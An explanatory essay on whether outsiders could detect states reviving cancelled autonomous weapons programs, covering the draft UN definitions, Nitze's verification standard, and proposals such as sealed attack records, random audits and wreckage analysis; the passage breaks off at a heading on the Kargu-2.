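# Monitoring whether states revive cancelled autonomous weapons programs

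## Autonomous weapons, cancelled programs and what a monitor would look for

In August 2023 the United States Department of Defense announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous drones within two years. In 2025 the department ended Replicator and continued the work under another name. This was legal and mostly public, but anyone who knew only that Replicator had ended would have wrongly concluded that the work had stopped.

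Governments have often publicly stopped weapons programs and later restarted them. Outsiders have decades of practice in detecting such revivals when the weapon is a missile or a warship. Autonomous weapons are newer, much of what distinguishes them is software, and no treaty covers them as of December 2026. Whether outsiders could detect a revival, and whether a state could credibly promise not to attempt one, depends a good deal on how "autonomous weapon", "program" and "promise" are defined.

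### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and engages a target without a human carrying out those steps. This definition follows wording negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that also covers weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from that December, defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", a system still counts if its users employ it only to destroy equipment.

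The word "can" is important in this definition. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's final session, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the experts understood the definition they were about to adopt. According to the United Nations transcript, it depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted it. A state therefore cannot escape the definition by calling a weapon a surveillance drone, or by insisting that its crews never use the autonomous mode. This makes a monitor's job harder, because purposes tend to appear in contracts and sales brochures, while a capability can go unnoticed in a weapon's software.

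The experts' definition covers a system even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Without that provision, a government might argue that whoever set the parameters chose the target, and nearly every weapon of this kind works within limits that people set beforehand. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes one example, the Israeli Harpy munition, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch a Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off. People decided in advance that hostile radars are military objectives, built the library and fixed how close a match must be. They did not decide to strike the particular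 radar that the Harpy attacks, because at launch they may not have known it was there. The Harpy itself performs that step, which Sari calls individuation.

A weapon falls outside the definition when people pick the particular target themselves, as they do when they send a missile to a bridge. Delegates disagreed about groups of targets. The wording they considered on the last day excludes a weapon sent against a "specific group of targets". The chair explained this as a group determined by the personnel behind the attack, such as a particular formation. A class of objects from which the system chooses for itself does not count as a specific group. In a transcript from earlier in the week, from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate called the exclusion a loophole, arguing that an operator's judgment about a group of targets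 loses its value the longer the weapon operates and the more ground it covers. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each member.

This matters for monitoring because an inspector could not tell from the weapon what personnel had decided before an attack. An exclusion that depends on their decision is hard to reconcile with a definition based on capability, and a state accused of reviving an autonomous weapon could easily reply that its officers always choose the group.

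### Programs, capabilities and promises

Replicator was a program, meaning an organized effort with its own name, office, money and contracts. A capability is what a force can do with the hardware, software and people it has, whether or not there is a named program. Closing a program does not by itself remove the drones already delivered, the code, the test data or the operators who have learned to use them, so the capability decays more slowly than the organization, if at all.

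The restart time, which is how long a state needs to turn a stopped program into a usable weapon, depends on how much of the program survives. It could be years if the weapon depends on unusual hardware and the production line is gone, or days if the weapon is an ordinary drone lacking one software function.

Cancellation means a public decision to end a program for any reason, and the reason affects how likely the program is to return. A ministry that cancelled a program over its cost may want it back when the parts get cheaper. If the program failed technically, for example because its sensors could not tell a tank from a truck, better image recognition may be enough for the ministry to reconsider it. A program that ended when one government left office can return under the next. Legal objections seem more lasting, but engineers can often meet them by adding a step in which an operator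 confirms the target, and a later team can remove that step.

None of these decisions amounts to a promise. Most cancellations are not renunciations, which are public promises not to build or use a kind of weapon. A defence minister who tells parliament that a drone project has run over budget has promised other states nothing about the next one. If the ministry starts again two years later under a new name, it may have misled its own legislature, but it has not broken a promise to another state. The same conduct by a state that had renounced autonomous weapons would be a violation. The two cases can look identical to an observer, with the same engineers flying the same drone at the same range. Before calling a revival a breach, a monitor therefore has to establish whether the state promised anything, to whom and in what words. The wording matters because a state that promised only not to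 use a weapon is still free to build it.

### The forms a revival can take

A revival is the return of a cancelled program's work, under the old name or a new one. In the simplest case, as with Replicator, the office closes or changes its title, another office takes over the staff and contracts, and officials stop using the old name in speeches. They may do this because new officials like new names, not to hide anything.

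A state can also divide the work into components. One laboratory develops a seeker, another develops a navigation module, the army buys launchers, and a separate project trains software to recognize vehicles in video. Each component is dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and forbidden uses. The CCW definition is little help here because it depends on the components working together. The December 2025 draft refers to a "functionally integrated" combination, and when delegates argued over that phrase in September 2026, New Zealand's representative said the important point was that the parts operate together to enable identification, selection and engagement. There is therefore no autonomous weapon to find until someone joins the components, which may be the quickest part of the work.

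A state may also keep a small research team at work after cancelling a program, as a hedge, with no present plan to build anything. Officials usually have a respectable reason for this, since defending against other countries' autonomous weapons requires knowing how they work. The December 2025 draft contained a similar allowance, under which states could have kept systems incapable of lawful use for training and for developing countermeasures, in the minimum quantity necessary. It is debatable whether such a hedge counts as revival, since no weapon results, but it shortens the restart time, and a worried neighbour will care more about that than about the label.

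The fourth form is a software change to a permitted weapon. A drone that finds vehicles by itself, marks them on a screen and waits for an operator to approve the strike would become an autonomous weapon if the approval step were removed. Its airframe, factory and budget line would stay the same. Some weapons in service already leave much of the selection to software. The Lieber Institute article gives the example of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with a target-recognition mode that compares what its seeker detects with characteristics of target types learned before the strike. Users set the policy on whether it may switch to a secondary target. Under the chair's reading of the CCW definition, such a function arguably counts even when it is switched off. The chair's statement did not address functions that the owner could upload the night before an attack, which are harder to classify.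 The December 2025 draft asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but each state would have reviewed its own.

Any of these can happen in secret or in the open. In an open reversal, a government announces that it no longer accepts its earlier restraint and resumes work. Treaties usually provide for this; a state leaving a CCW protocol must give a year's notice. Outsiders then have nothing to detect, but must decide how to respond. In a secret revival, the government keeps affirming its promise while its engineers break it. Much real conduct probably falls in between, with the work appearing in public documents under a title that few people outside the ministry would connect with the cancelled program.

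### Monitoring, verification and Nitze's test

Monitoring means collecting information about what a state is doing, while verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping a specific promise. For example, taking a satellite photograph of a launcher at a test range is monitoring, and concluding that the launcher breaches an agreement is verification. Outsiders can monitor autonomous weapons today, but states have made almost no specific promises about these weapons that outsiders could verify.

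Some of the information comes from the satellites, radars and listening stations a state uses to watch another state, which diplomats call national technical means. The phrase comes from the American-Soviet agreements of 1972, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's. On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility, base or weapon. It needs the host's consent, which governments normally give in a treaty. A confidence-building measure is weaker than either. It is a voluntary or agreed exchange of information or visits that reduces suspicion without proving compliance. For example, a government may calm its neighbours somewhat by inviting foreign officers to watch a drone demonstration, but the officers see only what their hosts choose to show.

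No method catches every violation, so monitors need a standard for how much detection is enough. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, gave the best-known one to the Senate in 1988, when he defended the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Under his standard, verification is effective if a state would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and so deny the violator the benefit. Verification can meet this standard even if it misses minor cheating.

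For monitoring to work in time, the time outsiders need to notice a revival, plus the time they need to respond, must be shorter than the time the violator needs to field something significant. Suppose a state needs eighteen months from resuming work to having a useful force, its rivals notice after six, and they need nine more to deploy a defence. They have three months to spare. If the revival is instead a software update to drones the state already owns, and takes only two weeks, the rivals' defence would come more than eight months too late even if they noticed on the first day.

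Significance is harder to define, and the comparison with Nitze's treaty is only approximate. A few hidden nuclear missiles could matter a great deal, but a few drones that choose their own targets probably would not. A state might need thousands of them to change the course of a war. Building that many unnoticed would be difficult, which should help the monitor unless the state already has thousands of legal drones that wait for an operator's approval.

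### What states have promised as of December 2026

States have promised very little. At a review conference in November 2026, the CCW's parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had wanted to start negotiating a rulebook. The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the diluted result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Most of the convention's parties wanted negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that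 76 states were in favour in September, 70 of them parties to the convention.

A state that revives a cancelled autonomous weapons program does not currently break any treaty on such weapons, but the general law of war still governs any attack it carries out.

The parties do have a "set of elements" for a future instrument, which the experts adopted by consensus at the end of their September session. Under the December 2025 version, states were not to use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause superfluous injury, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. States were also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons incapable of lawful use. The rule on manufacturing was the valuable one for monitoring a cancelled program, because a state could breach it in peacetime.

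It seems not to have survived. On 3 September 2026 the chair, In den Bosch, removed a paragraph from the draft. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Austria's delegate described the paragraph as the one that "contained manufacturing and other issues". In den Bosch explained, according to the session transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. The chair added that the matter might return in negotiations on an instrument. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also lacks earlier references to design and development, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Most of the remaining text concerns use, precautions,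 and legal reviews that each state conducts for itself. Under such rules, a government could fully rebuild a cancelled program and be in breach only when it used the weapon unlawfully.

The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee that watches over the laws of war, made a broader proposal in a working paper for the September session. It recommended that any binding instrument prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used" to target humans directly. Because this would cover design as well as use, a monitor would have something to look for before the first attack.

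The December 2025 draft has no clause on verification. The nearest provisions encourage states to exchange their legal-review practices voluntarily, and require them to keep internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. The exchange would be a confidence-building measure at most, and in the investigations each state would be investigating itself. The final report of September 2026 very probably has no verification clause either. Ambassador In den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the review conference, and listed what the elements cover: the definition, the application of the law of war, human judgment and control, the reduction of risks, and responsibility and accountability (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The list did not include verification, which would be a strange omission if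 the report had a clause on it.

Human Rights Watch mentions no verification measure in its account of the report, and notes that references to traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon arrived at its target, were removed. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the recorded understanding that the report does not require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Some governments disclose more at home, as the Pentagon does in the reports on autonomous weapons that Congress requires.

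## The view that promises about autonomous weapons cannot be verified

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and national security, took this view in its 2021 final report. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because states had not agreed on a definition and nobody could verify compliance. The commissioners also expected that promises from Russia and China would be empty and that a ban would therefore mainly restrain countries that obey international law.

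The commissioners wrote that "there is no feasible technical manner" for states to show one another whether a particular weapon is autonomous. Inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside the weapons, which states would be unlikely to grant because revealing it would endanger their own systems. NSCAI called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but the commissioners left room for agreements on specific technologies once someone could verify them. They also wanted the Defense and Energy departments to develop technology that would let a state demonstrate how a weapon works without giving away sensitive details.

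It is hard to attribute the verification argument to any government. The commission only advised, and two of its three reasons would hold even if inspectors could read all the code. Some of the objections that governments made in 2026 concern law and wording. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the expert group that accepting the text did not mean it was acknowledging settled customary law. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the November conference's final report. The drafts probably contained no verification clause for governments to object to, so nobody knows whether the United States or Russia would accept binding rules if inspectors could enforce them.

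The opponents' position has moved little. The commission endorsed an existing American policy against a ban, and the United States and Russia were still resisting binding rules in November 2026. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts about a dozen opponents and 130 states in favour. The experts adopted a definition by consensus in September, which somewhat weakens the commission's complaint about definitions but not its complaint about verification.

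### From identical aircraft to replaceable software

The argument starts with an armed drone that needs only a software change to attack without an operator's approval. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues more generally that a "smart" bomb or missile may look just like a "dumb" one. An observer may be able to see the sensors but not the algorithm that uses them.

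Inspectors have faced lookalike weapons before. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that were identical from the outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons because their warheads differed. Software gives off no similar signal to measure. Fujimoto and Benz add that methods for working out what a neural network does are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. This leaves inspectors somewhat worse off than the commission described, because even full access to the code might not settle what a target-recognition network will do. However, the step in which an operator approves an attack is probably ordinary code and easier to find.

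States have good reasons to keep a drone's software secret. A rival who could study it might learn which vehicles the drone recognizes, what sort of decoy would fool it and how it behaves when someone jams its radio. That information would be useful in a war whether or not the drone was autonomous.

Even if a state let inspectors examine a drone's software, and they found that the drone could not attack without approval, their finding would cover only the version they saw that day. CNAS points out that the state could update the software after they left, quickly and across many weapons, far more easily than it could build more missiles. A state with an autonomous version ready could install it on an inspected drone that evening, while converting an inspected missile factory would take time.

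CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed technical ways to verify such promises. Inspectors could examine only the parts of a drone that control its weapon and confirm that no AI can command them, which would keep the rest of the drone private. They could check whether the drone has AI chips and what those chips control. To detect later changes, they could record a cryptographic hash of the approved software, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the code. They could also fit a device that monitors the radiation the computer gives off as it runs and look for unfamiliar patterns.

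CSET presents these as ideas that need more research, and they seem better suited to monitoring a cooperative state than one determined to cheat. A hash helps only if inspectors can return to the same drone and be sure that the software they check is the software it runs, so it doesn't help with drones they never saw. An army would also be reluctant to go to war with a foreign monitoring device attached to its weapons.

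Another option is a ban that does not depend on inspecting software. CNAS suggests that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. Inspectors would have a much easier job, but armies would have to give up remotely controlled drones that the CCW definition does not cover, and an army that relies on them would probably refuse.

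States could instead monitor the computing power used to develop AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways of doing this, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs. These are meant for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. A drone's software runs on a small onboard computer, and training it to recognize vehicles need not take nearly that much computing power, so most of this monitoring would miss it.

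### Why an honest state might refuse inspection

A state with nothing to hide might still refuse to open its software to inspectors, even though refusing can look like bad faith. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* with a model of one state that could arm and another that watches it. An agreement has to be transparent enough for the watching state to catch cheating. It also has to keep the watched state secure, so inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or to build up its own forces.

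If one leaves out the discounting of future payoffs, a state has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the agreement, meaning what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the cheating state gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the most the cheating state can lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is its expected net gain from cheating.

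Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive, but they can also expose military secrets. An agreement therefore needs a τ high enough to deter cheating and low enough for the inspected state to allow safely. If no τ meets both conditions, no agreement with inspections will work.

For the armed drone, λ is high, because the only remaining task may be to load software, and k is small. Without inspections, τ is close to zero. To raise it, inspectors would have to examine the code, which also contains the dangerous secrets. A state gains little from a few dozen autonomous drones (G is small), so an agreement that tolerated small violations would need less monitoring than a total ban. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than a limit of zero. Tolerating small violations helps little, however, if the state can update ten thousand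 drones at once.

The model also fits software imperfectly. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can arm only modestly in one period, and that everyone learns of a new weapon as soon as it exists because its owner wants to use it as leverage. A state that secretly updates its fleet's software overnight would violate both assumptions.

One result of the model is more encouraging than Nitze's test. If inspectors could see all cheating and learn nothing else of military value, an agreement would make sense even when one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. The slow side would be just as slow without the agreement, and both would save money in the meantime, so a two-week software update does not by itself rule out an agreement. The difficulty is what a state would have to reveal for others to notice the update.

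Coe and Vaynman support the theory with historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could follow the building of such large ships. They never agreed on limits for aircraft because factories and planes could be switched from civilian to military use. Inspectors could have told the difference, but Britain did not want them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far British stocks of war material had run down, and its First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

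Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A state's refusal to show foreigners its drone software will be similarly poor evidence of what the software does.

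In negotiating the 1987 missile treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. It settled for access to a single production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones. The equivalent for a drone would be a test that confirmed the approval step without disclosing anything else. CNAS sees some hope in future methods for checking software without exposing it, but the owner could still replace the software afterwards. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who would report only whether a state had complied. Such an inspector could keep a state's secrets, provided the state did not suspect the inspector's staff of working for its rival, as Iraq had reason to suspect.

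### Drones as a dual-use technology

Political scientists have since extended this theory by asking which technologies make the trade-off worst. They look at how easily an observer can tell military versions of a technology from civilian ones, which determines how much inspection an agreement needs. They also look at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much an inspector would learn about other things.

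Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from most other military activity, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft, and states have accepted intrusive inspections there. Navies and shipping companies use ships for many purposes, but a battleship is easy to recognize, so states could rely on their own intelligence instead of inspections.

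Arms control has the worst prospects for technologies that are widespread and whose military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. In a comparison of 24 weapon technologies, these include drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. The only agreement in the group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

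Suppose an agreement limited armed drones, and inspectors visited a commercial drone factory to check that it was not secretly making armed ones. The owner and the defence ministry would both want to keep them out. The inspectors would see how many drones the country could produce in wartime, which would help an enemy choose targets, and they might also learn how the company builds its motors and batteries.

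A ban on autonomous weapons would be even harder to verify than this suggests, because inspectors would have to do more than tell military drones from civilian ones, which is the distinction the theory is about. They could be certain that a drone was military, with a warhead and an army serial number, and still not know whether it attacked by itself. The software problem is mainly about that second question.

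The comparison of 24 technologies provides weaker evidence than it appears to, because five cases are few and politics may explain some of the failures. A technology can also change groups. In the early 1960s, American analysts had trouble telling Soviet missiles from space rockets, and they wanted inspections. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos while the space rockets still used launch pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Autonomous weapons might also become easier to recognize if armies come to deploy them differently from remotely controlled ones, though nothing obliges them to.

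### How much the argument proves

These points make a convincing case that no inspector can certify in advance that a state lacks the capability to use autonomous weapons, which is a problem for a total ban. The argument applies most directly to a state that already owns suitable drones and only needs to change their software. A state that cancelled its program before it had suitable aircraft or a trained recognition system has more work left, and more of that work happens outside a computer.

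Even if this argument is correct, outsiders can look for traces of an organized program without reading any code. A program needs engineers, managers, contracts and places to fly, and it usually spends money that someone records. Outsiders may find only that a ministry is paying for work on target recognition, which falls well short of proof that it has broken a promise, but a monitor trying to notice a revival does not need proof at the outset. Outsiders may also be able to check how a state has used a weapon, since an attack may leave records and wreckage.

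The commissioners still saw value in some promises that could not be verified. They wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. NSCAI conceded that nobody could verify these commitments but argued that they could still be stabilizing, because a state that feels fairly confident about its rivals has less reason to build a risky system itself. The commissioners did not extend this reasoning to autonomous weapons, presumably because they thought those weapons had much greater military value and that Russia and China would cheat. Better inspection technology would not necessarily change that judgment, because it is about incentives.

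CNAS also lists agreements that had no formal verification system, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 protocol against poison gas. States kept to such agreements largely because they feared retaliation in kind, which depended on the enemy being able to notice a violation. Soldiers attacked with gas would notice it, but soldiers attacked by a drone may have no way of knowing whether a person or a program chose them as targets.

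## The view that attacks can be checked after the fact

An army that keeps records can know whether a person or a program chose a drone's target. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013) based a verification scheme on such records in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, which they wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. They shared the sceptics' doubts about inspecting software, so their treaty would also require a responsible person to select the target and order the attack every time a robotic weapon uses force. An international organization could later check whether a person had done so.

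*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) restates the scheme and explains why it checks only how weapons are used. Altmann, a physicist, would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, but around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. A rule requiring human control would let them keep the drones. It would also exempt some defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react.

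Under the rule Gubrud and Altmann proposed, a commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. The operator would have to take some unmistakable action to start each attack. A crew that launches a Harpy without knowing which radar it will find could hardly comply.

### How the sealed records would work

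Suppose an operator at a control station fires a missile from a drone at a vehicle. The station records the video and other data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands it receives and issues. It also records who the operator and the responsible commander are. It might identify them by physical keys that both must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work. The recording runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to attack. The drone separately records the missile launch, the time and some of its own data. The army keeps both recordings.

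Gubrud and Altmann would also install a "glass box" at the station and another on the drone. It is called that because its design and software are public, so inspectors know exactly what it does. Each box computes a hash of the recording beside it and stores the hash with the time.

A hash is a short code computed from a file, as in CSET's proposal for detecting altered software. As a toy example, take a record that consists only of the time of an attack, 14:07, and the operator's number, 32, which together make 140732. Multiply each digit by its position and add the results:

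1×1 + 4×2 + 0×3 + 7×4 + 3×5 + 2×6 = 64

The box stores 64. If someone later changes the operator's number to 42, the sum becomes 69, and anyone who compares it with the stored code will notice.

This toy function is easy to cheat. A forger who also changes the time to 04:06 gets 040642, which adds up to 64 again. Real hash functions produce much longer codes and scramble the input so thoroughly that a forger cannot feasibly construct a second record with the same code. If the record is too unpredictable to guess, nobody can work back from the code to the record either. An outsider could find a six-digit record by trying all million possibilities, but could not guess every pixel of a video.

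The time stamps show whether the order came before the shot and so could have caused it. Suppose the station's box records the order at 14:07:31 and the drone's box records the launch at 14:07:33. If the drone had instead fired by itself at 14:07:29 and someone had added the order afterwards, the order would have a later time stamp than the launch. Straight after the attack, the station also sends its hash and time stamp over the radio link, and the drone's box stores them, which shows that the two were in contact at the time. These checks work only if the two clocks agree closely and the army cannot reset them.

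Inspectors from the treaty organization would download the hashes during regular visits to bases, or receive them through a secure channel. Someone who stole all the hashes would learn nothing useful about the war. Months later, but probably not much more than a year, the organization would ask for the original recordings of particular attacks and compute their hashes again. If the new hashes matched the old ones, the army had not altered the recordings since the attack, and inspectors could examine them to judge whether a person had chosen the target.

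Researchers have suggested much the same for AI data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes storing hashes of a computer's memory at random moments, so that a developer can later give auditors the full contents and show that they are genuine. Checking those contents might take skilled engineers a long time. Checking a drone operator's video would probably be easier for an inspector, at least when the operator's decision is visible.

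The delay only partly solves the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, which is that inspections can expose military secrets. The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years, and a year-old video would still reveal much about what a drone's camera can see and how its operators work. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details of an attack. That would require hashing the recording in small pieces, because an inspector who has only one hash of the whole recording cannot check part of it alone.

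### Weapons destroyed in their own attack

Many armed drones attack by crashing into the target and exploding, so the glass box on board would be lost. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, so that the station can store the data and compute both hashes.

Keeping all the records at the station gives up much of the scheme's protection, because one army computer then produces all the evidence. With two boxes, a cheat has to make the records on two separate devices agree, and inspectors can examine the drone without relying on the station. The drone also has to transmit until just before it strikes, which an enemy's jammers may prevent. An operator might lawfully choose a tank, lose the link, and let the drone's camera follow the tank for the last few hundred metres. The record would then stop before the explosion, much as it might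 if the drone had chosen the tank itself.

Altmann acknowledges that rules for weapons that destroy themselves have not been worked out. This is a large gap, because drones of this kind are now common and an army can afford to lose them in great numbers. Altmann also calls the added cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, and notes that armed forces routinely record their remote-control attacks anyway. This is more plausible for a large drone that flies hundreds of missions than for a cheap one that flies once.

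### How many violations random audits would catch

Nobody could review every attack in a long war. Altmann suggests that inspectors choose some at random and others that look suspicious, such as those with a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that split into more groups than the army could have had operators for.

Random selection works better than one might expect. If a share v of the recorded attacks broke the rule, a randomly chosen attack is clean with probability 1 − v, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − v)^n. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

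1 − (1 − v)^n

If 2% of attacks broke the rule and inspectors audit 100 of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Auditing 149 attacks raises it to 95%. The total number of attacks hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 149 audits would give about the same chance for 10,000 attacks as for a million.

Rare violations are much harder to catch. If one attack in a thousand broke the rule, inspectors who audited 100 attacks would have less than a 10% chance of finding a violation, and they would need to audit about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Missing such rare violations may be tolerable, since a handful of autonomous attacks is unlikely to decide a war.

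The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every violation they see. If they recognize only half, the 87% falls to about 63%. The formula also assumes that the army cannot influence which attacks the inspectors choose. Sealing the recordings helps with this, because the army has to commit to all of them before it knows which ones the inspectors will want.

Above all, the formula assumes that the army logged every attack. Suppose it carried out 10,000 attacks, 200 of which broke the rule, and logged only 20 of those 200. An audit of 100 logged attacks would then have about an 18% chance of finding a violation. If it logged none of the 200, the chance would be zero no matter how many audits the inspectors did.

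### Missing and staged records

Gubrud and Altmann anticipated that records might be missing. Under their proposal, states would have to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organization, and inspectors would regularly check that the glass boxes worked. The box on a weapon could detect a shot independently, so an army could not hide the shot just by switching off the recorder at the control station. To cheat, the army would probably have to use unregistered drones.

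Altmann would look for those attacks by collecting witness accounts and searching the internet. If a video shows a drone hitting a truck and the state has no recording of the attack, it would have to explain why. The drone may have belonged to someone else, or jamming may have cut the link. A treaty would have to say how many missing recordings an army may blame on the war before inspectors treat them as violations. Without such a limit, an army could discard incriminating recordings and claim they were lost in the fighting.

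Staged records are harder to deal with. A matching hash shows that nobody changed a recording after the box sealed it, but the recording may have been staged from the start. An army could let software choose every target and pay someone to press the button each time. It could also have the station issue orders automatically while a camera filmed someone's hands. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. The personal keys, the view of the operator's hands and the inspected boxes are meant to make faking records laborious, and they might if the army had to fake thousands of attacks consistently.

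After-the-fact checks are less effective against an operator who is really present but approves whatever the software suggests. Inspectors could measure how long each decision took, and they would suspect an operator who approved a strike every two seconds for an hour, but not one who waited twenty seconds each time and still approved everything. Approving strikes this way breaks the rule that commanders must not rely on a machine's assessment, but inspectors would have trouble proving what a commander had relied on.

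In 2024, eleven years after the original proposal, Altmann still listed cheating and ways to counter it among the subjects researchers need to study systematically. The glass boxes also still needed development and testing.

Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argued that the scheme would deter states from using autonomous weapons because they would expect to be found out. Whether it would deter them depends on how much they fear the consequences. An audit that comes a year late fails Nitze's test, since the violator has already had the military benefit. A government that thinks it is losing a war will probably accept some embarrassment a year later, but one that is fighting a smaller war and cares about its allies' opinion might not.

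The scheme is more useful to an honest state, which could use the sealed recordings to refute a false accusation. Altmann suggests that states could start doing this without a treaty, as a confidence-building measure, if they gave the hashes to an intermediary that both sides trust. For now, states could try the idea only in this form.

### What wreckage can show

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, proposes a way to check attacks afterwards without the attacking state's cooperation. He argues that arms control has traditionally focused on production because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need special materials and skills. A simple autonomous weapon needs little more than basic programming, and hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves. He concludes that monitors should concentrate on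 weapons in use. Armies that send out thousands of drones also lose thousands, and investigators can collect the remains.

A downed drone may contain flight logs, images and video, and its parts can also indicate whether it could act autonomously. Kallenborn considers the lack of any means of receiving commands strong evidence of autonomy. A chip designed for AI is much weaker evidence, because a drone under human control may use one to process video or to steer during its final approach. But Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that the drone could not act autonomously.

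These inferences are not conclusive. A person may have chosen the target of a drone without a receiver and entered its coordinates before launch, as with many cruise missiles. The absence of an AI chip is also weaker evidence against autonomy than Kallenborn suggests, because a Harpy selects its own target by matching radar signals, which does not require one. Nor does a receiver show that a person was in control. Gubrud had pointed out that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a radio link is presumably meant to operate by itself, but that a weapon with a link may be able to do so too.

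Kallenborn also expects military drones to be harder to examine than commercial ones, because they may destroy themselves or encrypt their data. Other evidence can then help, such as intercepted orders or signs that more drones were adapting to events than a team of operators could coordinate. Investigators have faced these difficulties in two much-discussed cases.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

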